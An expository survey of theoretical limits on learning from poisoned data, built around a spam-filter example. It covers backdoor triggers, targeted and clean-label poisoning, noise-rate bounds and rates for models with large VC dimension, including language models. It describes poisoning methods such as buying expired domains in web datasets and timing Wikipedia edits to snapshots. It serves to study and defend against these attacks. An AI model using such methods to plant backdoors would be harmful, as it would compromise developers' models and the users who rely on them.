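# Theoretical limits on learning from untrusted data: when backdoor risk cannot be removed

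## What does it mean to train on untrusted data, and what is a backdoor?

Machine learning builds a model from examples instead of hand-written rules. A developer runs a *learner*, which is any procedure that turns a training set into a model, and then uses the model on new inputs. The classical theory assumes that the training examples and the later inputs are drawn independently from the same source. That assumption fails when the developer takes data from the public, because some of the people who supply it may care how the model behaves. *Untrusted data* are training examples that someone other than the developer could have written or changed. *Poisoning* means adding, replacing or removing training examples to change what the trained model does.

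The learner receives n examples, an attacker controls k of them, and η = k/n is the poisoned fraction. The developer may know roughly how large η could be, but does not know which examples are the attacker's.

Suppose a mail provider trains a spam filter on 100,000 messages that users have marked "spam" or "not spam". An attacker contributes 50 of them by opening accounts, sending those accounts spam that contains the odd phrase "marmalade lighthouse", and marking it "not spam". Here n is 100,000, k is 50 and η is 0.05%. No other message contains the phrase, so it always appears with the label "not spam", and a filter that fits its data closely will learn the association. The provider then tests the filter on fresh mail, where the phrase doesn't appear, so the accuracy looks normal. Later the attacker adds the phrase to a real spam campaign, and the filter lets it through.

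The filter now has a *backdoor*: it behaves as the attacker chose on inputs carrying a *trigger* (here the phrase) and normally on other inputs. The formal definition in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) adds two conditions. First, the trigger must not change the correct answer, so spam with the phrase in it is still spam. Otherwise any edit that turned a spam message into a legitimate one would count as an attack. Second, the learner must have available a function that fits both the clean and the poisoned examples without error, so that neither the training error nor the test error looks odd. Whether such a function exists depends on what the paper calls the memorization capacity of the problem.

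Large models take in far more outside material than a spam filter does, and much of it can change after someone has chosen it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that image datasets are often released as lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls what later downloaders receive from it. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images. Wikipedia reaches training sets through snapshots taken on a predictable schedule, and an edit made just before a snapshot stays in it even if a moderator reverts the edit minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English articles this way, leaving aside rate limits and bans. They looked for signs that anyone had exploited expired domains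 to poison the image datasets and found none. The maintainers of six datasets have since published cryptographic fingerprints of the images. Checking downloads against these exposes swapped files but also rejects many that changed for innocent reasons.

### What the attacker wants

An attacker could use 50 poisoned messages to plant a trigger, raise the model's overall error, or force a mistake on chosen inputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes these as separate attacks in its taxonomy.

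The oldest aim of data poisoning is to raise a model's overall error. NIST describes a 2008 attack on spam filters that used spam stuffed with long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on it began to discard real messages, which soon makes a filter useless. Even a modest η can raise error substantially. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) added 3% of poisoned data to a set of film reviews and raised a linear classifier's error from 12% to 23%, even though the defence discarded outliers before training. But this damage shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, so a developer who monitors them will usually notice it.

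*Targeted poisoning* aims to cause a mistake on one particular input, which the attacker knows but the learner does not. Suppose an attacker has written a fake invoice and wants it to get past a spam filter to one company's accounts desk. The attacker may only need to mark near-copies of the invoice as "not spam". The invoice needs no trigger, and one wrong answer among millions of messages barely changes the filter's accuracy.

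A backdoor is more useful to the attacker than either, since it works on messages the attacker has not yet written. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) describes it as a second task that the model learns beside its main one, and contrasts it with targeted attacks, which only make the model memorise particular data. However, the attacker has to act twice, first by altering the training set and then by sending a message that contains the trigger phrase. The paper also notes that the attacker's costs grow roughly with the number of examples they must compromise, so it matters whether backdooring a language model takes a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the training set.

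These aims need separate theorems, and a guarantee against one can give no protection against another. A filter with 99.9% accuracy on ordinary mail may still let through every message that says "marmalade lighthouse", because such messages are too rare in ordinary mail to add much to the error. The usual theorems on targeted poisoning have a similar gap because they bound the share of *ordinary* inputs on which an attacker could force a mistake, and ordinary inputs almost never contain the trigger.

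### What the attacker can do

*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) distinguishes four attacks, each limited to k examples: replacing examples with anything, only flipping their labels, only adding examples, and only removing them. An attacker who opens accounts and reports messages is adding examples. Replacing existing examples requires more access, which an attacker might get by breaking into the mail provider or, on the web, taking over an expired domain. Steinhardt and colleagues let their attacker add but not modify data because systems constantly collect new data, while changing old data requires compromising the system first.

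Some attackers cannot choose labels. If the provider's own staff labelled every message, they would label the 50 spam messages as spam. The attacker would then need *clean-label* poisoning, in which every poisoned example has its correct label.

It can also matter whether the attacker picks which examples to corrupt. Under malicious noise, chance decides which examples the attacker can corrupt, each with probability η. Under nasty noise, the attacker sees the whole clean sample before choosing. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the answer depends on whether the learner must work for any distribution of data. If it must, then any class that a fast algorithm can learn under malicious noise can also be learned by a fast algorithm under nasty noise, with a somewhat larger error. If the distribution is known and fixed, nasty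 noise can be harder by an arbitrarily large factor, given a standard cryptographic assumption.

In principle, any protection gained by keeping the training set secret from an attacker can also be gained by collecting more data. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that a learner that withstands an attacker who must plan the corruption without seeing the clean sample can be made to withstand one who sees it first. The learner does this by collecting a larger sample and training on a random part of it. In their proof, the larger sample grows as the fourth power of the original, so 1,000 examples become at least a trillion, up to a constant factor, which is impractical for a real filter. Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the attacker knows both the clean data and the algorithm, following the security principle that a defence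 should not rely on secrecy.

Many learners make random choices, such as how to shuffle their data or which settings to start from. An attacker who knew those choices in advance could rehearse the training run and adjust the poison until it worked. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) showed that this knowledge need not help the attacker, because for any learner whose random choices stay private, there is another that does at least as well on every distribution even when the attacker can see its random choices.

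An impossibility result proved for a weak attacker generally also holds for every stronger one, so it is more significant than one that assumes a strong attacker. For defences, a proof against a strong attacker is more significant, because it generally also covers every weaker one.

### How flexible is the learner?

The damage also depends on the *hypothesis class*, the set of functions that the learning problem allows as answers. For example, a crude spam filter might look only at a message's length and mark the message as spam if the length falls between a lower and an upper limit. Each pair of limits gives one function, and all these functions together form the class of intervals on a line.

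This class can label two messages, of 200 and 500 words, in all four possible ways, because an interval can contain neither length, only 200, only 500, or both. If we add a message of 900 words, one labelling becomes impossible. An interval that contains 200 and 900 must also contain 500, so no function in the class can answer "spam, not spam, spam". The same is true for any three different lengths. The *VC dimension*, written d, is the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way, so intervals have d = 2. The class of filters that give each of 10,000 words a weight, add up the weights and compare the total with a cut-off has d = 10,001.

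With clean data, and ignoring computing time, a class can be learned to any accuracy from enough examples exactly when d is finite. With poisoned data, the size of d matters in another way. In a rigid class, examples from all over the training set help determine the answer on any one input, whereas in a flexible class the answer may depend on only a few similar examples. The attacker can then use the whole budget on those few.

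Theorems also differ in what they assume about the clean data. The *realizable* setting assumes that some function in the class makes no errors on it. For the crude filter, this would mean that all spam falls within one band of lengths and all legitimate mail falls outside it. The *agnostic* setting does not assume this. For example, the best possible interval might still misclassify 4% of messages because some newsletters are as long as spam. No learner restricted to intervals can avoid that 4%, so the theory measures *excess error*, the learner's error minus the error of the best function in the class. A learner that misclassifies 7% of messages here has an excess error of three percentage points. For any filter this simple, real mail surely belongs to the agnostic setting. The realizable assumption is easier to defend for very large models.

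### How to read an impossibility theorem

Typical negative results show that for every learner, there is a data distribution and an attack that together force at least a certain amount of error. The distribution and attack can depend on the learner, as in the game that Chornomaz and colleagues define for targeted poisoning. The developer first chooses a learner. The attacker, knowing this choice, picks a distribution, from which n training examples and one test input are drawn at random. The attacker sees all of them and alters up to a fraction η of the training examples. The learner trains on the resulting data, and the attacker wins if the model gets the test input wrong.

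So the bad distribution may be different for each learner. In the example of the 50 messages, the Marmalade Lighthouse could be a café in one town, where nobody else uses the phrase and 50 customers marked its spam-like newsletter "not spam". In another town, there could be no café, and the same 50 messages could come from the attacker. The two training sets are identical. A filter that lets the phrase through is wrong in the second town, while a filter that distrusts rare phrases is wrong in the first. Every filter therefore fails in at least one town, but there is no single town where all filters fail.

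No single realizable distribution makes every learner fail. For any such distribution, a learner that ignores its data and always returns the correct function for that distribution makes no mistakes, however much poison there is, though it would be a terrible learner anywhere else. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) words its lower bound as though one distribution defeats all learners, but its proof fixes the learner first and then finds a distribution on which that learner fails, which is the version to rely on.

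For targeted poisoning in the agnostic setting, the bad distribution doesn't have to change with n. Chornomaz and colleagues showed that for each learner there is a single distribution on which the attacker can force the same order of excess error at infinitely many sample sizes, as long as η stays the same. A developer with a fixed source of data therefore can't rely on collecting more of it to avoid this error.

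A positive result shows that a single learner keeps the error below some level for every distribution and every attack within the budget. When that level matches the one from the negative results, up to a constant, the best possible guarantee is known up to that constant. Hanneke and colleagues put no limit on the learner's computing time, so the limits they prove come from missing information and will not change with faster hardware.

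In a theorem of this form, "unavoidable" means that no learner can guarantee good performance on every distribution the theorem allows. The mail provider cannot tell from the 100,000 messages which town it is in, and a better algorithm will not help, though outside information, such as a phone call to the café, would. The theorems do not show that every trained model has a backdoor. That conclusion would also require an actual attacker, data of the unlucky kind, and an error that follows a trigger instead of merely occurring somewhere. A filter trained in the town with the café has no backdoor.

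## Why can no learner remove all the damage that poisoned data does?

The two towns with the same 100,000 messages illustrate the argument behind most limits on learning from poisoned data. If two different truths can produce the same training set, no learner can be right about both. But the marmalade phrase is too rare to affect the overall error much. To force the overall error up, an attacker needs the two truths to differ on inputs that occur often.

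Suppose that a prize-draw bulletin, identical in every inbox, makes up a share ε of clean mail. Consider two possible worlds that differ only in whether the bulletin is spam or a newsletter that people signed up for. In both, the attacker gains control of each training example with probability η and can replace it with anything. This is the malicious noise described in the previous section.

In the world where the bulletin is spam, clean copies labelled "spam" arrive at a rate of (1 − η)ε. The attacker uses every available slot for a copy labelled "not spam", and these arrive at a rate of η. In the other world the labels are the other way round. The training data look the same in both worlds when

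η = (1 − η)ε, or equivalently ε = η/(1 − η).

The filter has to give the bulletin one label or the other. Either label is wrong in some world, and in that world the filter misclassifies a share η/(1 − η) of all mail.

With η = 1%, the bound is 0.01/0.99, or about 1.01%. In a training set of 100,000 messages, the attacker controls about 1,000 and the other 99,000 are clean. If the bulletin makes up 1.01% of clean mail, the set contains about 1,000 clean copies with the right label and 1,000 poisoned copies with the wrong one. A million messages would contain about 10,000 of each, so a larger set doesn't help.

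"Unavoidable" here refers to overall error: no learner can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η) in every world that the problem allows.

### From Valiant to Kearns and Li

Leslie Valiant, who founded the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) theory of learning in 1984, introduced this attacker a year later. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), he gave algorithms that could learn some simple classes despite a little malicious noise, and he suspected that learning was feasible only at very low noise rates. Kearns and Li confirmed this in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993). They proved that a learner can keep its error below ε only if η is below ε/(1 + ε), which is the bound above rearranged. Their rule of thumb was that 90% accuracy requires less than about 10% bad data.

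The theorem applies to any hypothesis class containing two functions that both accept one input, both reject another, and disagree on two more, with each function accepting one of those two and rejecting the other. Nearly every class of interest contains such a pair. The theorem holds regardless of how much computing time or how many examples the learner has. The proof is also symmetric, as *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) points out in restating it, so either world can be the real one. An attacker with more than the necessary η gains nothing from the surplus, but the attack still works because the attacker can toss a biased coin to decide when to supply honest examples.

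Careless labelling does much less harm than a malicious attacker who controls 1% of the data, because the attacker uses all of it on one message. If users mislabel 1% of messages at random, about 99 in 100 copies of the bulletin still carry the right label, and more data will make the majority clearer. Kearns and Li contrast their bound with earlier work showing that, for some classes, learners can cope with any rate of random label errors below 50%.

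Learners that see only one kind of example can tolerate much less poison. Imagine a filter that checks 10,000 yes-or-no features, calls a message spam if it has every feature on some list, and learns the list from reported spam alone. Kearns and Li's theorem implies that, to keep its error below 1% on both spam and legitimate mail with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the filter could tolerate only about one poisoned example in a million. The proof uses 10,000 worlds instead of two. In each world a different message is legitimate, and the attacker adds it to the reported spam just often enough that all 10,000 messages appear equally often. Each of these messages is rare, so the attacker needs very little poison.

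With both kinds of example, a learner can reach the η/(1 − η) bound in the realizable setting by choosing the function in the class that disagrees with the fewest training examples. The true function disagrees with at most the k poisoned examples. The chosen function disagrees with no more examples than the true one does, so it makes at most k mistakes on the n − k clean examples. Its error rate on the clean examples is therefore at most k/(n − k) = η/(1 − η). If the class has finite VC dimension and there is enough data, the error rate on new mail will be close to the rate on the clean examples.

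### An attacker who takes examples away

The malicious attacker cannot choose which clean examples to overwrite, so nearly all the clean copies of the bulletin survive. In *PAC learning with nasty noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) introduced nasty noise, which gives the attacker that choice. They proved that no learner can then guarantee an error below 2η for any non-trivial class.

The bulletin can now be twice as common. Suppose it makes up 2% of mail, so that 2,000 of the 100,000 messages are copies, all correctly labelled. The attacker switches the label on 1,000 of them. Half the copies are now labelled "spam" and half "not spam", and η is still 1%. The extra factor of two arises because each switch both adds a wrong label and removes a right one.

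The same factor appears in the guarantee. A learner that picks the function that disagrees with the fewest training examples makes at most k mistakes on the clean examples that remain. It may also misclassify the k examples that the attacker removed, so it could be wrong on up to 2k of the n original messages. Bshouty and colleagues showed that for any class with finite VC dimension, enough data brings the error as close to 2η as the developer likes.

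### Does it help the attacker to see the data?

To produce the factor of two, the attacker only needs to be able to change correct examples, and does not need to see the sample first. The bound would still be about 2η if the attacker decided in advance to switch the label on every second copy of the bulletin, without knowing how many copies the sample would contain.

That fits Blanc and colleagues' comparison of malicious and nasty noise. With unlimited computing time, the fewest-disagreements rule handles both, and the errors differ only by a constant factor. For fast algorithms, their conversion turns an error of e under malicious noise into roughly e(1 − η) + η under nasty noise, so an error of η/(1 − η) becomes roughly 2η.

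Blanc and Valiant neutralise an attacker who sees the data by using a larger sample, so that the attacker doesn't know which part of it the learner will train on. One of their examples shows why some increase in sample size is necessary. Suppose a source produces values that are all equally likely, and the task is to estimate how many different values there are, up to a million. The learner needs roughly 1,000 examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the attacker must plan deletions in advance, but roughly a million if the attacker sees the sample first. An estimate from 1,000 examples depends on a handful of repeated values, and an attacker who can see the repeats can delete them.

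In one setting, no amount of extra data makes up for the advantage an attacker gains by seeing the sample. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, studied estimating a whole distribution instead of predicting labels. They found a class of distributions that a learner can estimate when an attacker adds data blindly, but not when the attacker sees the sample before adding to it. In the second case, no learner can keep the error within any constant multiple of η. This is consistent with Blanc and Valiant's result, because the larger sample they require grows with the logarithm of the number of possible inputs, which is infinite for this class. Lechner and colleagues call their example somewhat contrived. There are only finitely many messages of limited length, so this exception probably doesn't matter for a real filter.

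### Filters that hedge

All these bounds assume that the filter gives each message one fixed label. A filter that tosses a coin for the bulletin is wrong about half the copies in either world, which halves the damage. Kearns and Li remarked that their results also hold for predictions that involve coin tosses, but the two-worlds proof does not give the same constant for them. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, worked out the best possible constants. For η = 1% and plenty of data, the lowest errors that a learner can guarantee are:

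| Attacker | One fixed label per input | Hedged labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chance picks the examples (malicious) | 1.01% | 0.51% |
| Attacker picks the examples (nasty) | 2% | 1.5% |
| Attacker picks the examples, but the learner knows how common each input is | 2% | 1% |
| Attacker picks the examples, but can only change labels | 2% | 1% |

Knowing how common each input normally is lets the learner notice when one kind of message has become too frequent or too rare. A large enough set of unlabelled messages that the attacker has not touched can replace a full description of ordinary mail.

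Blanc also showed that the gap between the two columns depends on very common inputs like the bulletin. If no single message makes up much of the mail, the filter can toss a coin once for each distinct message and keep the result. It will then classify about half of the disputed messages correctly in either world. This weakens the case for the larger constants, because a developer could manually check a message that makes up 2% of all mail. But even the smallest figures in the table are proportional to η, so hedging reduces the unavoidable damage but doesn't eliminate it.

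### What the bounds assume

The two worlds must be close enough for the attacker's budget to cover the difference. If only two filters were possible and they disagreed on 10% of mail, an attacker who replaced 1% of the examples could not disguise one as the other. But most useful classes include filters that disagree on little enough mail for the attack to work. For instance, two cut-offs on message length can disagree on as small a share of mail as the attacker needs.

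Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017), in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, pointed out that the classical proofs rely on a carefully chosen distribution and on wrong labels. They considered attackers who must label every poisoned example correctly. If chance decides which examples such an attacker can replace, learning in the realizable setting remains possible for any η below 100%, and more data can drive the error towards zero, because clean examples keep arriving and nothing in the data contradicts them. An attacker who can use wrong labels makes the data worthless at η = 50% by labelling at random.

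Even when every label is correct, an attacker can do damage by choosing which examples to replace after seeing them. Suppose the bulletin makes up slightly less than 1% of mail and η is 1%. The attacker can replace every copy with another correctly labelled message, and the filter then has to guess how to classify a bulletin it has never seen. So a provider whose own staff label all the mail is still at risk from anyone who can delete messages before the filter is trained.

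The bounds also assume that the developer has no trusted examples. One trusted copy of the bulletin with its correct label would let the developer tell the two worlds apart.

Finally, η has to stay constant as the training set grows. If an attacker has placed 1,000 messages among 100,000 and can add no more, collecting another 900,000 clean messages lowers η from 1% to 0.1%, and the floor falls with it. If the attacker also contributes 1% of the new messages, the floor stays where it was, and more data removes only the error from having a limited sample. Under nasty noise with fixed labels, more data could bring a filter's error from 3% down to 2.1%, but no guarantee can go below 2%.

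Reaching the floor can also take too much computation, because finding the function with the fewest disagreements may require searching the whole class. Kearns and Li studied this problem for filters that look for a list of features. They showed that a fast learner restricted to such lists could approach the best tolerable η only if set cover, a classic hard optimisation problem, also had a better fast approximation. A practical learner may therefore suffer more damage than these theorems show is unavoidable.

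### Where the errors fall

A 1% error rate may be tolerable if the errors are spread at random, but it is dangerous if an attacker chooses where they fall. With random errors, the filter would get 10,000 out of a million messages wrong, and few of those would matter much. In the two-worlds proof, every forced error falls on a message that the attacker picked, and a filter with fixed labels gets that message wrong every time.

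Rare messages also take fewer false examples to attack. If a message has 50 clean copies, an attacker needs only 50 falsely labeled copies to balance the labels. As Hanneke and colleagues note, the classical work on malicious and nasty noise assumes the attacker does not know which input the model will be tested on. An attacker who does know can aim every corrupted example at that input, and can choose a different set of examples to corrupt for each possible target.

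## How often can an attacker force a mistake on an input of its choice?

An attacker trying to get a fake invoice past a filter cares about that one message, not the filter's overall error. Chornomaz and colleagues model this as a game in which the attacker picks a source of data, sees the training examples and a randomly drawn target, alters up to ηn of the examples, and wins if the trained model mislabels the target.

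The target is chosen at random only to measure how often an attack can succeed. If the attacker wins 3% of games, then for 3% of ordinary messages, someone targeting that particular message could have poisoned the training set so that the filter misclassified it. This share is the targeted error. This kind of attack is "unavoidable" if no learner can keep the targeted error below a certain level on every source of data.

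The attacker prepares a different training set for each target, so no single model makes all these mistakes. A filter with a targeted error of 3% might misclassify only 0.1% of mail in any one game.

A learner may get the target wrong even on clean data, or the attacker may be able to flip a correct prediction. Hanneke and colleagues point out that the targeted error is at least as large as the greater of the clean error and the share of inputs whose prediction the attacker can flip, and no larger than their sum. A good learner therefore has to be accurate and make predictions that are hard to flip, and these two aims conflict.

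### When the poisoned share shrinks, and when it does not

In the realizable setting, a learner can bring the targeted error to zero as the training set grows, provided η also falls towards zero. Gao and colleagues proved this with a simple learner that trains on √(n/k) examples picked at random, where n is the number of training examples and k is the number poisoned. Given a million messages, 100 of them poisoned, it trains on just 100, and the chance that these include a poisoned one is at most 1%. If n grows faster than k, the random sample gets larger while the chance of including a poisoned example gets smaller, so the targeted error goes to zero. This learner leaves nearly all the data unused, and it fails if the attacker knows which examples it will pick. For that case they gave a different learner, which trains many models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions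 by vote.

They showed that if η stays constant, however small, the targeted error can approach 100% for a learner whose error goes to zero on every clean source. Their example uses linear classifiers, which separate two kinds of input with a flat boundary, and data lying on two circles, one above the other. Suppose everything on the upper circle is spam and everything on the lower one is legitimate, so that a horizontal boundary between them is correct. To attack a target on the upper circle, the attacker flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the diametrically opposite arc of the lower circle. A tilted boundary now fits every example perfectly. Some clean source would produce exactly these data, so the learner has to adopt the tilted boundary and mislabel the target. The attacker can do this to any point on either circle.

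A learner can avoid this problem by accepting some error on clean data. If it ignores every pattern that too few examples support, it will never learn real details that affect a share of inputs much smaller than η, but an attacker cannot fake such details either. Hanneke and colleagues' learner does this by splitting the data into blocks of about 1/(7η) examples, training a model on each block and taking a majority vote. In the attack on the circles, the flipped arcs cover at most two-thirds of η, so about nine blocks in ten contain no flipped example and the majority vote is correct.

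### The whole budget on one message

Hanneke and colleagues showed that this learner's targeted error in the realizable setting is at most a constant times dη, and that no learner can guarantee an error below a smaller constant times dη. Such matching bounds are usually written Θ(dη).

The VC dimension d matters because the attacker can concentrate all its changes on the few training examples relevant to the target. Suppose d = 10, so the class can label some set of ten messages in every possible way. One of these messages is very common, and the other nine each make up 0.05% of mail. In a training set of 100,000 messages, each rare one appears about 50 times. With η = 0.1%, the attacker can alter 100 examples, enough to relabel every copy of whichever rare message is the target. The labels of the other messages don't help the filter, since the class allows every combination. The filter can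 only guess, and it will be wrong at least half the time. The nine rare messages make up 0.45% of mail, so the targeted error is at least about 0.2%.

An attacker who did not know the target could relabel only about two of the nine messages before the budget of 100 changes ran out. Knowing the target lets the attacker use all 100 changes against that message, whichever of the nine it is. This is why the factor of d appears here but not in the bounds on overall error.

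An attacker with ηn changes, however, can reach at most about a sixth of the blocks. That is enough to change the vote only on targets that many of the block models would have got wrong without the attack. Such targets are uncommon because the best learners, after training on N clean examples, have an error of at most about d/N, which is 7dη for blocks of this size.

Randomness does not change this rate, because the voting learner is deterministic and the lower bound holds even for learners that make random choices the attacker cannot see.

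### The poisoned coin

In the agnostic setting the rate is worse, and the learner needs to make random choices. Suppose a share p of a bulletin's recipients consider it spam, and the filter has to predict the next recipient's opinion. Predicting it from the training labels is like predicting the next toss of a biased coin from earlier tosses. Without poison, the filter can learn which opinion is more common and predict that, so its error is the smaller of p and 1 − p. But the attacker already knows the next recipient's opinion and can alter a share η of the training labels accordingly.

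A filter that follows the majority does very badly. If p is 50% and there are 100,000 labels, the number of "spam" labels will usually be within a few hundred of 50,000. An attacker who can flip 500 labels can nearly always push the majority to the wrong side. The filter's error is close to 100%, compared with 50% for a filter that ignores its data.

Hanneke and colleagues showed that every deterministic learner has this weakness. If all the labels are "spam", any sensible rule answers "spam", and if none are, it answers "not spam". At some value of p in between, the rule gives each answer half the time. At that point, almost every possible training set is only a few changes away from one that produces the opposite answer. For 100,000 labels, about 1,100 changes are enough in all but about one case in 100,000. The number of changes needed grows only a little faster than the square root of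 n, so the share of labels the attacker must change shrinks as the dataset grows, from about 1.1% of 100,000 labels to about 0.13% of ten million.

Hanneke and colleagues described this result as an error of at least twice the best possible, while Chornomaz and colleagues described it as an error close to 100%. Both descriptions are correct, because in the proof the forced error is close to 100% and the best possible error is at most about 50%. They agree when the best possible error is near 50%, as it is for the majority rule. For other rules, "twice the best" understates the forced error. For example, a filter that answers "spam" once 10% of the labels are "spam" would have an error near 100% on a bulletin where the best possible error is about 10%.

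Deterministic learners can still be useful. Hanneke and colleagues also gave one whose targeted error is at most a constant times the best possible error, plus a constant times dη. That bound could be good enough if nearly everyone agrees on how to label nearly all mail, but it means little when the labels are close to random.

### Blurring the tipping point

A randomized learner can avoid a sharp tipping point by gradually raising its chance of answering "spam" as the share of "spam" labels rises. Suppose this chance goes from near 0% to near 100% over a range of width w. Within that range, the learner often gives the less common answer, which adds an error of about w even without an attack. An attacker who alters a share η of the labels can raise or lower the observed share of "spam" labels by η, which changes the learner's chance of answering "spam" by about η/w. Widening the range therefore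 increases the added error but reduces the attacker's influence, and the two are about equal when w = √η.

Changing how the learner's probability of answering "spam" rises with p doesn't help much. That probability has to be near 0% when p is well below one half and near 100% when p is well above it, or the learner's error on clean data will be too high. It therefore has to rise somewhere in between, and the attacker can choose a coin at the steepest point. Chornomaz and colleagues used this argument to show that every learner's excess error is at least on the order of √η.

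A majority vote over a random sample of about 1/η labels achieves this rate. If η is 1%, the sample has 100 labels, and on average one is poisoned. Changing one label alters the outcome only if the vote is almost tied, which happens at most about 8% of the time.

Suppose there are d disputed messages instead of one, all equally common. The attacker again poisons only copies of the target message. These copies make up 1/d of the data, so the attacker can poison a share dη of them, and the excess error becomes about √(dη). The proof draws each message's p independently at random so that a learner cannot infer the opinion about one message from the opinions about others.

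Chornomaz and colleagues also found a learner that matches this rate, up to logarithmic factors, for every class of finite VC dimension. It first uses a small random part of the data to reduce the class to a finite list of functions. It then picks one at random, giving a function with training error L a probability proportional to e^(−tL), where the developer chooses t. Altering a share η of the examples changes each L by at most η, so it multiplies or divides each probability by at most e^(2tη). Raising t makes the choice more accurate but less stable, and the best value of t again gives a square-root rate. The method comes from differential privacy, a field that studies how to limit the effect of any one person's record on a published result.

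### What the two rates come to

For d = 10 and η = 0.1%, the realizable rate dη is 1% and the agnostic rate √(dη) is 10%. The table compares these rates with those for a smaller poisoned share and for the filter that weighs 10,000 words (d = 10,001). All figures omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| d | η | Targeted error, realizable | Targeted excess error, agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
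| 10 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10,001 | 0.1% | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 10,001 | 0.001% | 10% | 32% |

Cutting the amount of poisoned data by a factor of 100 cuts the rate of forced mistakes by a factor of 100 in the realizable case, but only by a factor of ten in the agnostic case. Screening contributors more strictly will therefore help a developer less if the labels are noisy.

The constants in these bounds matter a great deal, and nobody has determined them precisely. For d = 10 and η = 0.1% in the realizable setting, the best achievable targeted error is proven to lie between 0.03% and 42%. In the agnostic setting, the lower bound on the excess error is about 0.3%, and the upper bound is useless at these values because it improves on tossing a coin only when dη is below roughly one in a million. The rates therefore show how the risk changes with d and η, but they don't predict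 the error of any actual filter.

### Why the attacker gains nothing from seeing the random choices

Chornomaz and colleagues proved, with a short construction, that a learner does not need to keep its random choices secret. This holds even though a learner is effectively deterministic once an attacker knows all of them, and deterministic learners fail in the agnostic setting.

Any learner whose random choices are private can be converted into one that makes a single random choice. The new learner draws one random number r between 0 and 1 and answers "spam" whenever the original learner's chance of answering "spam", given the same training set and input, is at least r. Suppose that, for some target, the attacker can alter the data to move that chance anywhere between 52% and 60%. If r is 0.3 or 0.9, the answer will be the same whatever the attacker does. The attack can matter only if r lies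 between 0.52 and 0.60, which happens 8% of the time. An attacker who sees r will know whether the attack can work, but cannot move r into that range.

A deterministic learner fails because the attacker can pick a data source exactly at its tipping point. Here r sets the tipping point, so the attacker cannot aim for it as long as the source is fixed before the learner draws r. A developer who reuses the same published random seed for every model is running a deterministic learner, and an attacker who can choose which product or market to target might find one at the tipping point.

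Collecting more data from a fixed source does not remove the agnostic error either. The hard sources in the proof by Chornomaz and colleagues come from a finite list that does not depend on the sample size n. At every n, the learner fails on at least one source on the list, so it must fail on the same source at infinitely many values of n. The proof does not rule out that the learner does well on that source at some sample sizes in between.

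### An attacker who only tells the truth

If the mail provider's own staff label every message, an attacker can only add messages that end up with correct labels. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, studied this attacker in the realizable setting and allowed an unlimited number of additions. Correctly labeled additions can still cause a mistake on a chosen target, but they cannot raise the overall error much, because any function that fits the whole training set also fits the original clean data.

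Whether an attacker can force a mistake by adding only correctly labeled examples can depend entirely on the learner. The crude filter that marks a range of message lengths as spam shows this when all mail is legitimate. One learner that fits the data perfectly marks the longest range of lengths in which it has seen no legitimate message. The attacker can add legitimate messages of every length except those close to the target's, so that the longest gap surrounds it and the learner marks the target as spam. This works for practically any target that isn't already in the training set, so the targeted error is about 100%. Another learner marks the shortest range that contains all the known spam. Extra correct examples can only bring this range closer to the truth, so the attacker cannot cause any new mistakes.

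For linear classifiers with two or more features, no learner can prevent an attacker from forcing mistakes on a chosen input. In the proof by Blum and colleagues, all the clean examples lie on a circle drawn on a sphere and are labelled "spam". The attacker draws a second circle of the same size that touches the first only at the target, and adds as many points from it as there are clean examples, all correctly labelled "legitimate". The training data now contain two matching circles with opposite labels, and the learner cannot tell which one came from the attacker. If the first circle is genuine, the target is spam, and if the second is genuine, it is legitimate. Any prediction for the target is wrong in one of these cases, so the learner is wrong half the time.

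Linear classifiers become learnable again if there is a clear gap between the two kinds of input, but the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Some standard methods are fragile even against a single added example. One is the support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each kind. Blum and colleagues proved a bound which implies that, with 10,000 features, it could need about 10^33 examples to keep the targeted error below 1% when the attacker may add one correctly labelled example. This figure is for an unfavourable source of data, and a real mail provider's data would probably be more favourable.

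If the attacker can add at most k examples, about dk/ε training examples are enough to keep the targeted error below ε for any class. With n training examples, the targeted error is therefore at most about dk/n, or dη again. Blum and colleagues showed that some classes need this many examples, and that their learners work equally well when the added examples have wrong labels. So having trustworthy staff label everything does not improve the rate in the worst case, although it can help a lot for particular classes, such as ranges of lengths.

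### Models with an enormous d

The VC dimension d of a neural network generally grows with its number of adjustable weights, and large language models have billions of them. If d is a billion, the upper bounds guarantee nothing unless the attacker controls less than one example in a billion, because dη is otherwise above 100%.

The lower bounds apply to the worst source of data, in which up to d rare inputs have completely unrelated labels, so they don't show that an attacker can force a mistake on any input to such a model. Real text is different because what a model learns from one document helps it with many others. Even for linear classifiers, an easier source of data makes a large difference. Gao and colleagues considered inputs spread evenly over a d-dimensional sphere, where the attacker has to tilt the boundary past the target and relabel everything in between. They found that learning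 still succeeds if η is small compared with 1/√d, whereas the worst-case rate would require η to be small compared with 1/d. With 10,000 dimensions, these thresholds are 1% and 0.01%.

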